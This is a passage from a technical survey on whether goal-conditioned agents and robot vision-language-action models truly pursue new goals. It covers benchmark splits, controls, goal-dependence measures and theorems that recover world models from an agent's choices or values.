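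Fang and colleagues propose a remedy called *counterfactual action guidance*. Like SIMA's adjustment, it exaggerates the difference that the instruction makes, but it works on predicted movements instead of on the scores of actions:

a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

Suppose the old object is on the left and the requested one is on the right. From the picture alone, the model would move the gripper 4 cm to the left. With the instruction, it would move the gripper only 1 cm to the left, so the instruction shifts the movement 3 cm to the right. If ω is 1, the formula leaves that shift unchanged, and the gripper still moves 1 cm to the left. If ω is 1.5, the shift grows to 4.5 cm, and the gripper moves 0.5 cm to the right, toward the requested object.

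The movement without an instruction can come from the same model with a blank instruction, or from a second model that researchers train on pictures alone. On *LIBERO-CF*, Fang and colleagues report these results for π0.5:

| Version of π0.5 | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| Guidance from a blank instruction | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
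| Guidance from a picture-only model | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

Guidance was better at stopping the old task than at producing the new one. With the picture-only model, completion of the old task fell by 24.7 points, but completion of the requested task rose by only 8.5. On a real robot arm, guidance raised success by an average of 17.2 points. It also made each prediction take 1.6 to 1.7 times as long.

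The formula can only amplify an effect that the instruction already has, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot create a missing skill. If Chen and colleagues are right that a new instruction sometimes selects the wrong familiar task, guidance could amplify that mistake too. Larger values of ω also made the movements less accurate.

A seemingly simpler approach made things worse. Developers of image generators often randomly remove the text input during training so that one network can make predictions both with and without it. When Fang and colleagues did this with π0.5, success on new instructions in the Spatial part of the benchmark fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, because training without text had taught the model to rely even more on the picture.

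### Changing what the demonstrations require

Chen and colleagues change the training data instead. Their method, *equivariant counterfactual training*, pairs each demonstration with another that has the same instruction but a different scene, and therefore a different correct movement. A model that memorizes one movement per instruction can no longer fit the data, so it has to use the scene to decide where to reach.

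In LIBERO, they create the second demonstration in three steps:

1. Mirror the scene, for example so that a bowl on the left is now on the right. In some tasks, also shift the objects.
2. Transform the path of the gripper in the same way.
3. Replay the new path in the simulator, and keep it only if the robot completes the task.

The model then trains on both demonstrations in the same update. The loss for a pair is L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′), where L is the usual error in imitating a demonstration. The instruction ℓ is the same in both terms, but the scene (s or s′) and the movement (a or a′) differ.

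The two scenes also need to look different. In an early version for the Object suite, the researchers mirrored the scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The instruction alone no longer determined the correct movement, and the model could not easily tell from the image which of the two movements to make. Mirroring from left to right, or adding a shift, solved the problem.

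The full method raised π0.5's average success from 36% to 59% when objects had swapped places, and from 21% to 28% when the instruction asked for a changed task. The new demonstrations alone account for about 20 of the 23 points gained on swapped objects, and training on pairs together added the rest. Training on pairs helped more on CALVIN, a benchmark whose original demonstrations already contain suitable pairs, where it raised π0.5's rate of completing five tasks in a row from 58% to 76% with no new data.

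A test on a real robot arm shows the effect of variety most clearly, because the number of demonstrations stayed the same. The arm had to pick up one of four objects and put it in a box. One model trained on 400 demonstrations in a single layout, and another on 400 spread over four layouts. With the objects and the box in new positions, the single-layout model succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts and the four-layout model in 30, or 35 when its training also used pairs. More demonstrations of the same kind did not have this effect. In LIBERO, even with training on all the original demonstrations instead of a quarter of them, success on changed tasks and exchanged objects was still at least 34 points below success on the original tasks.

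The retrained model improved mainly on distinctions that its training data required it to make. When Chen and colleagues changed the destination in Spatial instructions, the ordinary π0.5 still put the bowl in the old place in 29 of 30 runs, while the retrained model did so in only 3. When they changed the name of the object, both models still picked up the bowl. Every Spatial instruction in training had named the same bowl, so training had not required the model to use the object's name.

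Demonstrations can also pair one scene with several instructions, and a few may be enough to help. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned a real robot on 20 demonstrations of the main task in each scene and up to two of each alternative task. The benefit was uneven. When asked to put a cup in a basket, the robot succeeded in 0 of 10 attempts with no demonstrations of that task, 2 of 10 with one and 8 of 10 with two. When asked to take the cup on the right, it succeeded in 0 of 10 attempts with none, 3 of 10 with one and 2 of 10 with two.

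### Robots that do follow new instructions

VLA models can sometimes be retasked despite these failures. In one real-robot test by Fang and colleagues, π0.5 was fine-tuned on a cup but not on the other two objects on the table, a cube and a basketball. When asked for these, it still succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the cube and 6 of 10 with the basketball. Its earlier training on many robots and tasks had apparently enabled it to act on words that the fine-tuning never used. In four of its five failures with the cube, it repeated the behaviour learned in fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning had partly hidden an ability the model still had. With only ten attempts per object, the exact rates are uncertain.

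Broad training also seems to help models follow reworded instructions. In tests by Yin and Zhang, π0.5 succeeded in 73.6% of 4,092 attempts with reworded instructions, compared with 46.8% for VLA-Adapter and 4.5% for SmolVLA, two smaller models. They also gave a slightly modified π0.5 the instruction for a different Goal task, and its success on the original task fell from 75.6% to 2.9%. The instruction therefore strongly influenced what the robot did in a scene that had several tasks in training. However, rewording tests whether a model understands new descriptions, not whether it can pursue new goals.

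A robot's failure to follow new instructions is also weak evidence about its internal structure. Chen and colleagues replaced the instruction features in real-robot models, including one trained on only 100 demonstrations in a single layout. A model with that training succeeded in 1 of 50 attempts with objects in new places. Yet replacing its instruction features redirected its predicted movements about as often as in the models that succeeded in most such attempts. It had an internal signal that selected the target, but it could not use that signal to move successfully in new layouts.

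## Which held-out goals test the pursuit of a new goal?

In one test, the robot model π0.5 followed most reworded instructions but few instructions for a different task in a familiar scene. Its fine-tuning data contained neither kind of instruction, so a researcher could call both new goals. The interpretation of success depends on the *held-out goal split*, which divides pairs of goals and environments into training and test sets.

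A stricter split rules out more of the simple ways to succeed. The table starts with the least demanding kind.

| Held-out goal | Delivery example | What success rules out | What could still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reworded goal | "Mug" instead of "cup" | A list of exact phrases | A stored route and a synonym |
| A goal between trained ones | The middle of a shelf, after practice at both ends | A list of exact targets | A blend of two stored movements |
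| A new pairing of known parts | The lamp in a building where it was never the target | One stored route per pair | Routes to rooms and a list of what each room holds |
| A longer sequence | A trip longer than any in training | A list of complete trips | Short trips joined end to end |
| A new element | A fifth object | Anything learned only from the four objects | Knowledge from earlier training |

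Rewording a goal leaves the correct behaviour unchanged, so an agent can pass the test by matching the new words to an instruction from training. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore reports separate scores for paraphrases and for new combinations of trained goals. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) sorts changes to a robot's task by whether they affect what the robot sees, its instruction, the behaviour it needs, or more than one of these. Only changes that affect the needed behaviour can test whether an agent pursues a new goal.

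A goal that lies between trained goals requires a different action, but often one close to an action the agent has already practised. The universal value functions of Schaul and colleagues did well on held-out goals scattered among the trained ones, but poorly when the held-out goals filled a whole room.

A goal with a new element seems to be the strictest test, though the agent must have learned about that element somewhere. *RDT2* (2026) tests a robot model on an unseen robot body, scene, object and instruction together. The unseen instructions are a weaker test than the unseen objects, because the researchers produced the instructions by varying the wording. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) keeps its test scenes, backgrounds, lighting and individual objects out of pretraining, but a robot could meet that standard by doing a familiar task with an unfamiliar cup.

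### Two splits for the delivery agent

Suppose the delivery agent trains on a different object in each of its four buildings. That leaves 12 of the 16 building-object pairs for the test. An agent that ignores its goal can recognize the building and fetch the object it practised there. It scores 100% in training and 0% on the held-out pairs.

Now suppose the agent trains on three objects in each building, with a different object held out in each. If it ignores its goal and always fetches the same training object in a given building, it scores a third in training and 0% on the four held-out pairs of building and object. It has to use the goal to do better in training.

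Both splits detect an agent that ignores its goal. An agent trained on one object per building may fail on the held-out pairs because nothing in training required it to read the goal. An agent that scores well when trained on three objects per building must have read the goal, so its failure on the held-out pairs is better evidence that it stored a separate answer for each pair.

### Measuring how new the combinations are

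In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) measure how novel a split is. They call the basic parts of a task *atoms* and their combinations *compounds*. In a good split, each atom is about as common in test as in training, while the mix of compounds differs as much as possible. For the delivery agent, we can treat the buildings and objects as atoms and the building-object pairs as compounds.

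They measure the similarity of two distributions, P in training and Q in the test, as

C(P, Q) = Σ pᵅ q¹⁻ᵅ

where p and q are the shares of one item in training and test, and the sum runs over all items. Identical distributions score 1 and distributions with nothing in common score 0. The divergence is 1 − C. For atoms, α is 0.5. For compounds it is 0.1, so that whether a compound occurs in training matters more than how often. A pair that makes up 25% of both sets adds 0.25 to the similarity. If it makes up only 1% of the training set, it still adds 0.18.

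Keysers and colleagues applied the measure to 239,357 generated questions about films, people and companies, which networks had to translate into database queries. Three standard network designs scored above 95% on a random split. When the researchers maximized compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02, all three scored below 20%. Across splits, compound divergence explained 81–88% of the variance in accuracy, while differences in length explained only 11–22%. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that accuracy also falls as compound divergence rises in networks designed to generalize to new combinations.

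However, compound divergence does not measure whether a split allows a goal-blind agent. Both delivery splits have the ideal values, an atom divergence of 0 and a compound divergence of 1, but only one lets an agent ignore the goal throughout training. The splits differ in how uncertain the goal is given the building, which is the limit in Lian and colleagues' inequality. This uncertainty is 0 bits with one object per building and about 1.6 bits with three equally common objects. Researchers should report it as well.

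### Trips that no recording contains

An agent that learns from recordings may have some walks from the stairs to the hallway and others from the hallway to the front desk, but none that includes both the stairs and the desk. Joining such walks is called *stitching*. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) defines it as reaching a goal from a state when both appear in the training data but never in the same trajectory.

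Collecting more recordings may not supply the missing pair of start and goal. If everyone who starts at the stairs turns off at the hallway, recording more of their walks won't add a trip from the stairs to the desk.

Imitation methods usually relabel each recorded action with a later state from the same walk as its goal, so they never train on the stairs and the desk together. Temporal-difference learning, which updates the value of each state from the estimated value of the next one, can connect them. If the hallway is five steps from the desk and the discount factor is 0.9, the hallway's value for the goal "desk" is about 0.59. The stairs are another five steps from the hallway, so training on walks from the stairs to the hallway then gives the stairs a value of about 0.35 for the same goal.

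D4RL is a popular set of mazes designed partly to test stitching. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of its test pairs already occurred in the training data, so imitation methods could score well without stitching. They collected new data in which each recorded policy stayed within its own region of the maze, then asked agents to cross between regions. Two imitation methods struggled to do this. Training on ten times as much data barely helped one of them, and adding network layers made no difference.

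They then changed the goals in the training data:

1. Take a recorded step whose goal is the hallway.
2. Find another walk that passes near the hallway.
3. Replace the goal with a later state from that other walk, such as the desk.

This improved both methods on five of six tasks. Without it, the agents still succeeded occasionally, which Ghugare and colleagues attribute to accidental regularities in the data. A low but nonzero score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of stitching.

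Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, found that temporal-difference learning is neither necessary nor sufficient for stitching. In one experiment, agents practised moving boxes to a neighbouring quarter of a grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. A temporal-difference method succeeded almost every time with one box and never with four, partly because agents sometimes spread the boxes over three quarters, an arrangement that never occurred in training. A failure on this test could therefore come from the new pairing of state and goal, an unfamiliar state, or both.

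A second experiment removed the unfamiliar states. Agents practised with three boxes, one already in place, and then had to move all three. Most methods did well, including some that learn only from the returns of whole attempts. Larger value networks narrowed the gap between training and test performance, although larger networks had not helped in the mazes. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, since the maze agents imitated fixed recordings and the box agents learned values from 500 million steps of fresh experience.

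An agent that stitches together parts of different trips must be using more than a list of complete trips, but it doesn't need a world model that is separate from its goals. The box-movers that succeeded stored values for pairs of state and goal, as a universal value function approximator (UVFA) does.

### Distances beyond training

*Horizon generalization* is a special case of stitching in which an agent practises reaching nearby goals and then succeeds at distant ones. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) connects it to *planning invariance*. An agent is planning invariant if it takes the same action whether its goal is the desk or a waypoint on the best route to the desk.

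The proof repeatedly doubles the distance over which the agent acts optimally. Suppose the agent acts optimally whenever its goal is less than 10 steps away, and the desk is 18 steps away. A waypoint halfway there is 9 steps away, so the agent takes the best step towards it. By planning invariance, it takes the same step when the desk is the goal. It therefore acts optimally for all goals less than 20 steps away, and repeating the argument extends this to 40 steps, then 80.

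The proof assumes that the agent has mastered short trips everywhere. It covers new pairings of familiar places but not unfamiliar ones. Planning invariance is not enough without that mastery. A policy that acts at random is perfectly planning invariant, because its actions don't depend on the goal, but it still fails.

Real agents succeed less often each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues use η for the fraction of success that remains after each doubling. After three doublings, an agent keeps about 51% of its success if η is 0.8 and about 13% if η is 0.5. In a simple navigation task, η was about 0.8 for a method whose learned distances obey the triangle inequality, so a detour through a waypoint is never shorter than the direct route. It was about 0.5 for methods that used ordinary straight-line distances between learned features. When simulated four-legged robots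 trained on goals at most 10 metres away, no method generalized perfectly to greater distances.

In the mazes of *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a four-legged robot learns either from long recorded trips or from recorded trips of at most four cells. With the short trips, it may need to join up to eight to reach a goal. The table gives success rates in percent, first for training on long trips and then for training on short ones.

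| Method | Medium maze | Large maze | Giant maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 29 → 45 | 24 → 3 | 0 → 0 |
| Contrastive value learning | 95 → 53 | 83 → 11 | 16 → 0 |
| Distances with the triangle inequality | 88 → 59 | 75 → 18 | 14 → 0 |
| Two-level policy | 96 → 94 | 91 → 67 | 65 → 2 |

The two-level policy uses one value function both to choose a nearby subgoal and to head for it. It joined short trips well in the large maze but almost never in the giant one. After practice on long trips, it succeeded in 65% of attempts in the giant maze, so the method can learn to cross that maze but lacked a way to assemble the crossing from short trips.

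### Controls for success and failure

Even a well-chosen split needs controls, and the easiest to run is a *goal-blind baseline*, such as the SIMA team's agent without language. In *HumanoidToolBench* (2026), a robot model broke blocks of ice in 77% of attempts with its usual instruction and in 84% when the instruction was "The weather is nice today." Each training scene had only one task, so the 77% isn't evidence that the robot followed its goal.

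Researchers can also give two goals in the same scene that need different actions, as *LIBERO-CF* does. It helps to also test rewordings of the same goal. *One Word, Different Action* (2026) checks that a robot's decision stays the same when only the wording changes, and that it changes when the task does. A robot that ignores language passes the first check but fails the second. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) puts information in the instruction that the robot cannot get elsewhere. In one task, the robot must reach a carrot without passing over a transparent barrier that its camera cannot see.

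Changing the goal mid-attempt is harder still, because the agent's progress suggests the old goal as strongly as the scene does. In *DeRail* (2026), a robot was on its way to put a bowl on a plate when the instruction changed to "remain still". The robot moved a substantial distance over the next 100 steps, even though the researchers had trained it on that command. Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, because standing still takes no skill.

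For most other goals, a failure could mean either that the agent did not pursue the goal or that it cannot do the task. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) separates these explanations by counting committed approaches to an object separately from completed tasks. A robot that reaches for the requested object and drops it has still used its goal. Researchers can also train a copy of the agent on the held-out pairs. If the copy fails too, the original's failure is weak evidence about how it handles new goals.

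The last control is to search all earlier training data for the test goals. *WorkBorne* (2026), a study of software agents, looked for 13-word sequences shared by its training and test instructions, then inspected 33 of the most similar pairs. Such a search would miss a video of someone doing the task. *RoboTrustBench* (2026) instead tested a video model on 30 cases from data released after the model. The scores were close to those on older data, but *RoboTrustBench* acknowledges that it cannot exclude indirect overlap.

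Overlap between training tasks and held-out tasks may be hard to avoid for robots with broad pretraining. The robot in the *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) averaged 53.6% progress on unseen tasks and 50.0% on seen ones. The report cautions that "unseen" is relative, because the pretraining data may contain related tasks.

### How much the action reveals about the goal

These controls check whether behaviour changes with the goal. We can also measure how much it changes. *Goal dependence* is the information that the agent's action carries about its goal when the state is already known. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) writes it as I(A; G | S), which is the average over states, goals and actions of

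log₂ [π(a | s, g) / π(a | s)]

Here π(a | s) is the agent's average behaviour in state s across all goals, which the paper compares to a habit. Goal dependence is zero if the agent behaves the same way whatever goal it is given.

Suppose the key and the lamp are to the left of a junction, the cup and the book are to the right, and all four requests are equally common. An agent that always turns the correct way has a goal dependence of 1 bit, and a goal-blind agent that always turns left has 0. An agent that turns left for 90% of requests for the key or lamp, but also for half of the requests for the cup or book, has about 0.15 bits. It turns the correct way 70% of the time, only 20 percentage points more often than the goal-blind agent.

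Evaluations should report goal dependence together with the success rate, because an agent that always turned the wrong way would also have a goal dependence of 1 bit. The result also depends on which states are tested. In a corridor that leads to all four objects, even an agent that always pursues the goal it is given has a goal dependence of zero.

Lian and colleagues' inequality concerns the same quantity in training data. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) prove in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* that this quantity cannot rise, and often falls, as the goals in relabelled training data become more distant. Suppose a robot arm moves three cubes in random order. The arrangement after the first move shows which cube the arm moved, which is about 1.6 bits of information. The final arrangement is the same for all six orders, so it gives no information about the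 first move.

They then tested whether this weakens the trained agent's use of its goal. Distant goals are also harder to reach, so they had a planner that knew the best route give every agent a series of nearby subgoals. Imitation agents that had trained on more distant goals still did much worse. The drop was smaller for agents trained with reinforcement learning. In both kinds of agent, training on distant goals made the action less sensitive to small changes in the goal input and more sensitive to small changes in the state.

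This sensitivity is only a local indicator of goal dependence, but it seems to matter for performance. Training agents on distant goals to match the sensitivities of an agent trained on nearby ones significantly improved performance across 16 environments. An agent that fails at a long trip may therefore be using its goal too little, even if it can physically make every part of the trip.

### What success on four held-out pairs can show

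Suppose the delivery agent trains on three objects per building, passes the controls, and succeeds on all four held-out pairs. Three kinds of agent might have produced this result. A *factored* agent's goals are separable in mechanism. A *lookup* agent has no entry for a held-out pair, so it picks one of the four objects at random. An *unfactored* network has no distinct goal variable, but interpolates well from the pairs it practised. The probabilities below are illustrative, and those in the last column are calculated as if the four tests were independent.

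| Agent | Success on one held-out pair | Success on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Factored | 0.90 | 0.656 |
| Lookup | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| Unfactored | 0.85 | 0.522 |

The factored agent is about 168 times as likely to produce this result as the lookup, but only 1.26 times as likely as the unfactored network. If all three were equally probable beforehand, the probabilities are now about 56% for the factored agent, 44% for the unfactored network and 0.3% for the lookup. Four successes therefore make memorization very unlikely, but they barely distinguish between the two agents that generalize.

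More tests of the same kind would add evidence slowly. If the agent is factored, an average of about 275 independent attempts would be needed to favour that explanation by 20 to 1. This assumes that the unfactored network succeeds five percentage points less often. With more training, it might also reach a success rate of 0.90, and then no number of attempts would distinguish the two explanations.

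A test on which the two agents differ more would need far fewer trials. If the unfactored network's chance of success fell to 0.45 while the factored agent's stayed at 0.90, four successes would favour the factored agent by 16 to 1. It is hard to know in advance which test will separate the agents this way. A harder held-out goal may lower both probabilities equally, so it may be better to keep the goal and change the building, as in transition revaluation.

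## Does success on many goals prove there is a world model inside?

Success on a much wider range of goals might show that an agent's goals are separable in information, even if success on a few held-out goals cannot reveal a separate goal variable. Separability in information requires only that someone can recover a goal-independent world model from the agent.

Richens and colleagues prove that this is possible if an agent does well enough on a large enough set of goals. Their proof relies only on the agent's choices, so it holds for any network design and any training method. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby sought a similar conclusion in their influential good regulator theorem (1970). But as Richens and colleagues point out, that theorem establishes only that certain controllers act deterministically. Conant and Ashby then count any such controller as a model, even one that takes the same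 action in every state.

### The agents and goals that the theorem covers

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. Every state must be reachable from every other, which rules out traps. The agent observes the full state and is deterministic, so the same history and goal always lead to the same action.

The goals are formulas of linear temporal logic. Each goal requires the agent to complete a sequence of sub-goals, or any one of several sequences. A goal's *depth*, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

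The *failure rate*, δ, compares the agent with the best possible policy. If the best policy achieves some goal with probability 0.6, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.54. An agent can therefore fail often at a hard goal and still have a low failure rate, as long as no policy could do much better.

If the agent keeps to a failure rate of δ on all goals up to depth n, its policy determines an estimate of every transition probability P. The error is at most

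√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

### How a choice between two bets reveals a probability

Suppose the delivery agent's grip on a cup succeeds nine times in ten. An observer who doesn't know this can find it out from the agent's choices:

1. Give the agent a goal with two alternatives. It can step north and then make ten grip attempts of which *at most* k succeed, or step south and then make ten attempts of which *more than* k succeed.
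2. Record only the first step, which commits the agent to one alternative.
3. Repeat this for every k from 0 to 10, and find the smallest k for which the agent steps north.
4. Divide that k by 10.

The agent can't control how many attempts succeed after its first step. It can always return to the cup for another attempt, and the goal has no deadline, so it can only use that first step to choose the better bet. When k is 8, the probability of "at most 8" is 0.26 and that of "more than 8" is 0.74, so the best agent steps south. When k is 9, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, so it steps north. The estimate is 9/10, which happens to be exactly right, but a switch at 9 shows only that the grip's success rate is between about 0.84 and 0.93.

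An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. With a failure rate of 0.7, it can accept a bet only 30% as good as the alternative. It could therefore step north when k is 8, since 0.26 is more than 30% of 0.74. It could not when k is 7, because "at most 7" has a probability of only 0.07. The agent has to switch at 8, 9 or 10, so even this agent's choices place the estimate between 0.8 and 1.

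The method works because the agent makes repeated attempts, and counting successes gives the observer a known scale for measuring the unknown probability. The observer had no such scale when the agent chose between two hatches. Richens and colleagues prove their result about such one-step goals using a case where every action has the same chance of success, so every choice is optimal whatever that chance is.

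### How precise the recovered model is

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.053 at depth 201. Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one for getting into position and one for the outcome, and the first step adds another, so these depths correspond to 25 and 100 attempts. Quadrupling the number of attempts halves the maximum error.

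Greater depth can also make up for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent still gives an error of at most 0.053 if it maintains that level to depth 1,801.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a floor panel gives way one time in a hundred, the permitted error at depth 201 is slightly more than 0.01, so the recovered model may give this event a probability of zero. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions without having learned that the panel can give way.

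The theorem also guarantees little about common events when goals are short. At depth 5, an estimate of a 0.5 probability can be off by about 0.37, so it could fall anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. The unseen formulas in *SpecRLBench* have about five targets each, so even a near-perfect score on them would imply very little about the agent's world model under this theorem.

### Agents that are good at some goals and hopeless at others

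Few real agents have the same failure rate on every goal. Richens and colleagues therefore tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them.

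The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models. This table gives the average error in the transition probabilities:

| Depth of the goals | After 500 steps of experience | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Errors stopped falling beyond a goal depth of about 200, probably because deeper goals measure the agent's knowledge more precisely but cannot correct its mistakes. The agent's mistakes were corrected only when it got more experience.

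However, each of these agents learned an explicit model from its experience and used it to plan its actions. The recovery procedure had access only to those actions. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure can find a model in an agent that has one, even if the agent's performance is uneven, but it does not test whether agents without an explicit model acquire one by learning many goals.

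In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in principle to the assumption of a single failure rate. They prove that if a deterministic agent bases each action only on the current state and the goal, and is not optimal, its failure rate exceeds any fixed value below 1 once goals are deep enough. Small weaknesses compound, so if one of the delivery agent's routes works 95% as often as the best route, the agent succeeds only about 8% as often as the best agent would on a goal that requires 50 such trips (0.95⁵⁰). Richens and colleagues note that their bound gives any desired precision at a great enough depth, but imperfect agents of this kind cannot maintain their failure rate at such depths.

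Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time. They use goals whose best achievable success rate depends only on that transition, so an agent's ignorance of the basement doesn't affect their conclusions about its grip. For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, their bound is about 0.055 with 25 attempts, roughly half that of Richens and colleagues. With more attempts, Lu's bound levels off near 0.03, while Richens's keeps falling.

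The published procedure also takes the true transition probability as an input, and issues a certificate only if the agent's choices are consistent with it. Researchers can therefore use it to check an agent against an environment they already understand, but not to learn how an unfamiliar one works.

### Agents that act at random or cannot see where they are

The original theorem requires a deterministic agent, but many trained policies choose at random between actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to these policies. The observer now looks for the point where stepping north becomes more likely than stepping south.

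This requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a fair coin between the two bets always succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. The bound is also looser than for a deterministic agent. For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, it is about 0.19 with 25 attempts and 0.08 with 100, compared with 0.105 and 0.053 for a deterministic agent.

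The same bound holds if the agent cannot observe the full state, even if all states look alike to it. An agent in total darkness can't tell whether it is beside the cup, yet, surprisingly, its policy must contain a model of the building. Cifuentes explains that, because the goals have no deadline, the agent can wander at random after its first step. It will eventually make all ten attempts, and it may achieve the goal without noticing. It needs to use its knowledge only once, to choose the better bet, which requires knowing how often the grip works.

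The result requires goals that refer to the true state of the world. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, an agent could be optimal without any knowledge of the world. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking a long time.

This case also shows that the theorem assumes the agent is good at judging odds, but doesn't require any skill at finding its way around. The tests of simulated agents and robots measured whether an agent could reach and handle things, and seldom required it to choose between two uncertain outcomes. High scores on those tests are therefore not the kind of success from which the theorem derives a world model.

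The goals in the original proof are also impractically long. With 25 attempts, each goal must list about 34 million possible orders of success and failure. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough. For example, the agent might choose between a single attempt that fails and a run of successes. If the grip works nine times in ten, the best agent prefers 21 successes in a row (probability 0.109) to one failure (0.1), but prefers one failure to 22 successes (0.098). From those two choices, we can infer that the grip's success rate is between about 0.897 and 0.900.

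### Working back from values to dynamics

Agents trained with reinforcement learning often store values as well as a policy. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, show how to recover transition probabilities from the values that an agent assigns to actions, given its policy and the reward function for each goal. (Jonathan Richens is also one of the authors.)

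The method uses the fact that the value of an action is an average over its possible results. Suppose the delivery agent can press a lift button that takes it to floor 1, 2 or 3. The first three columns of numbers give the value of arriving on each floor, and the last gives the value of pressing the button.

| Goal | Floor 1 | Floor 2 | Floor 3 | Press the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
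| Lamp | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.525 |

The cup's values imply that the lift goes to floor 1 with probability 0.25, since 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. The other 0.75 could be divided in any way between floors 2 and 3 without changing these values, because both floors are equally good places from which to fetch the cup. Different world models can therefore produce the same values, a problem researchers call *value equivalence*. The lamp's values resolve it here, because they fit only if the lift goes to floor 2 with probability 0.5 and to floor 3 with probability 0.25.

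Each goal supplies one equation, so an agent with values for enough different goals determines a unique world model. Letcher and colleagues prove how many are enough when the values are exact:

| Environment | Goals that guarantee a unique answer |
|---|---|
| Finite, each action has one certain result | One, for almost any reward function |
| Finite, each action has at most N results | 2N − 1, or N − 1 if the observer knows which results are possible, for almost any reward functions |
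| Finite, any degree of randomness | As many as there are states, for almost any reward functions |
| Continuous, each action has one certain result | Targets that cover the whole space, if the agent earns a reward only near its target |

The exceptions to "almost any" include some common cases. If an agent in a maze earns a reward only at the cup, all squares five steps from the cup have the same value, so the value of moving to one of them doesn't identify which one it is. Giving each square a slightly different reward would remove the ambiguity.

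Variety of goals is also hard to replace with more information about one goal. Letcher and colleagues describe environments with as few as four states in which the values for a single goal do not determine the transitions, even when those values are known for every possible policy and discount factor. For continuous environments with random outcomes, their proofs that the transitions are uniquely determined cover only agents that follow the same policy whatever the goal, which excludes agents that can be retasked.

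The method, *P-learning*, starts with a guess about the transitions, checks whether it is consistent with the agent's values, and adjusts it until it is. In a grid of four rooms, one goal was enough to recover the transitions almost perfectly when the outcome of each move was certain. Four goals were enough when wind could blow the agent off course, and 20 when moves could teleport it.

The most striking result comes from Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agent trained on only four target positions for the arm's fingertip, far fewer than the proofs require. Its values were inaccurate, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, but the recovered model's error was only 0.00012. Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside this model, and these did nearly as well as possible on goals unlike those in training, including making the joints turn at particular speeds.

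Unlike the 20-state agents, the Reacher agent had no explicit model, so this is better evidence that learning goals can produce one. In another experiment, two agents learned to drive a car up a hill, one from target positions and the other from target speeds. The models recovered from them were nearly identical, and about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth, so they shared most of their errors. Those errors must come from something the two cases have in common, such as the training method or the extraction procedure, so a recovered model may contain things that were not in the agent.

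### A model that the agent may never use

The Reacher agent could not have pursued the speed goals itself, because its goal input was a fingertip position, which cannot express a speed. Its values contained enough information about speeds to plan with, but the researchers had to extract that information and train a new policy on it. The agent's goals were separable in information, but this did not make the agent itself more flexible.

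Richens and colleagues' theorem likewise leaves open whether an agent uses its model. In the grip example, the observer needed the agent's first step for 11 values of k. An agent could store these 11 steps, "south" nine times and then "north" twice. The observer would still recover a success rate of 0.9, although the agent has no entry for the grip and calculates nothing about it.

If the grip wore out and its success rate fell to 0.5, four of the 11 stored answers would be wrong, whereas an agent that calculated its bets from a stored success rate would have only one number to correct. Both agents have the same policy before the change, so the theorem supports the same conclusion about them. It supports separability in information but does not show which mechanism an agent uses.

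The observer applies the same procedure to every agent in every environment that meets the conditions, and the procedure's only input is the policy. The value 0.9 must therefore come from the agent's choices, even in the case of the stored answers, where someone might object that the model is really in the observer's calculations. The procedure has an advantage over probes, which are small models that researchers fit to a particular network's internal activity, because with a probe it can be unclear whether the information was in the network or in the probe.

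The procedure depends on knowing the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning, which uses a world model and a goal to find a policy, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a policy and a world model to find a goal. Their method uses a policy and a goal to find a world model, so if the observer is wrong about the goal, the recovered model can be wrong too. For example, if the agent confuses success with failure when it interprets the goal, it switches at 1 instead of 9, and the observer concludes that the grip works one time in ten.

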